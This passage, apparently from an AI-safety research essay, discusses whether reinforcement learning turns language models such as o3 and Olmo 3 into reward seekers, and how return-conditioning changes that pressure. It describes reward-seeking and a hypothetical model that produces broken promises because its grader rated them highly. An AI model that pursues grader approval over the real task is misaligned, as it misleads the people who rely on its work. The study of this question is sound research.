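The effect may not be universal. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. The study was one person's project during a course, and the o3 versions had no safety training. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that any amount of reinforcement learning produces a reward-seeker.

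The variety of the training may explain part of the difference, since more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely in the toy model from *Physics of RL*. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. This framework could help researchers test such arguments.

Conditioning on a fixed set of human successes removes much of the pressure towards reward-seeking, but asking for a high rating still means asking for whatever the grader rates highly. If a return-conditioned model learned from documents that its grader rewarded broken promises, a good prediction of a highly rated episode would include a broken promise. The developer could at least ask for a lower rating or leave the rating out, which isn't possible with the late version of o3.
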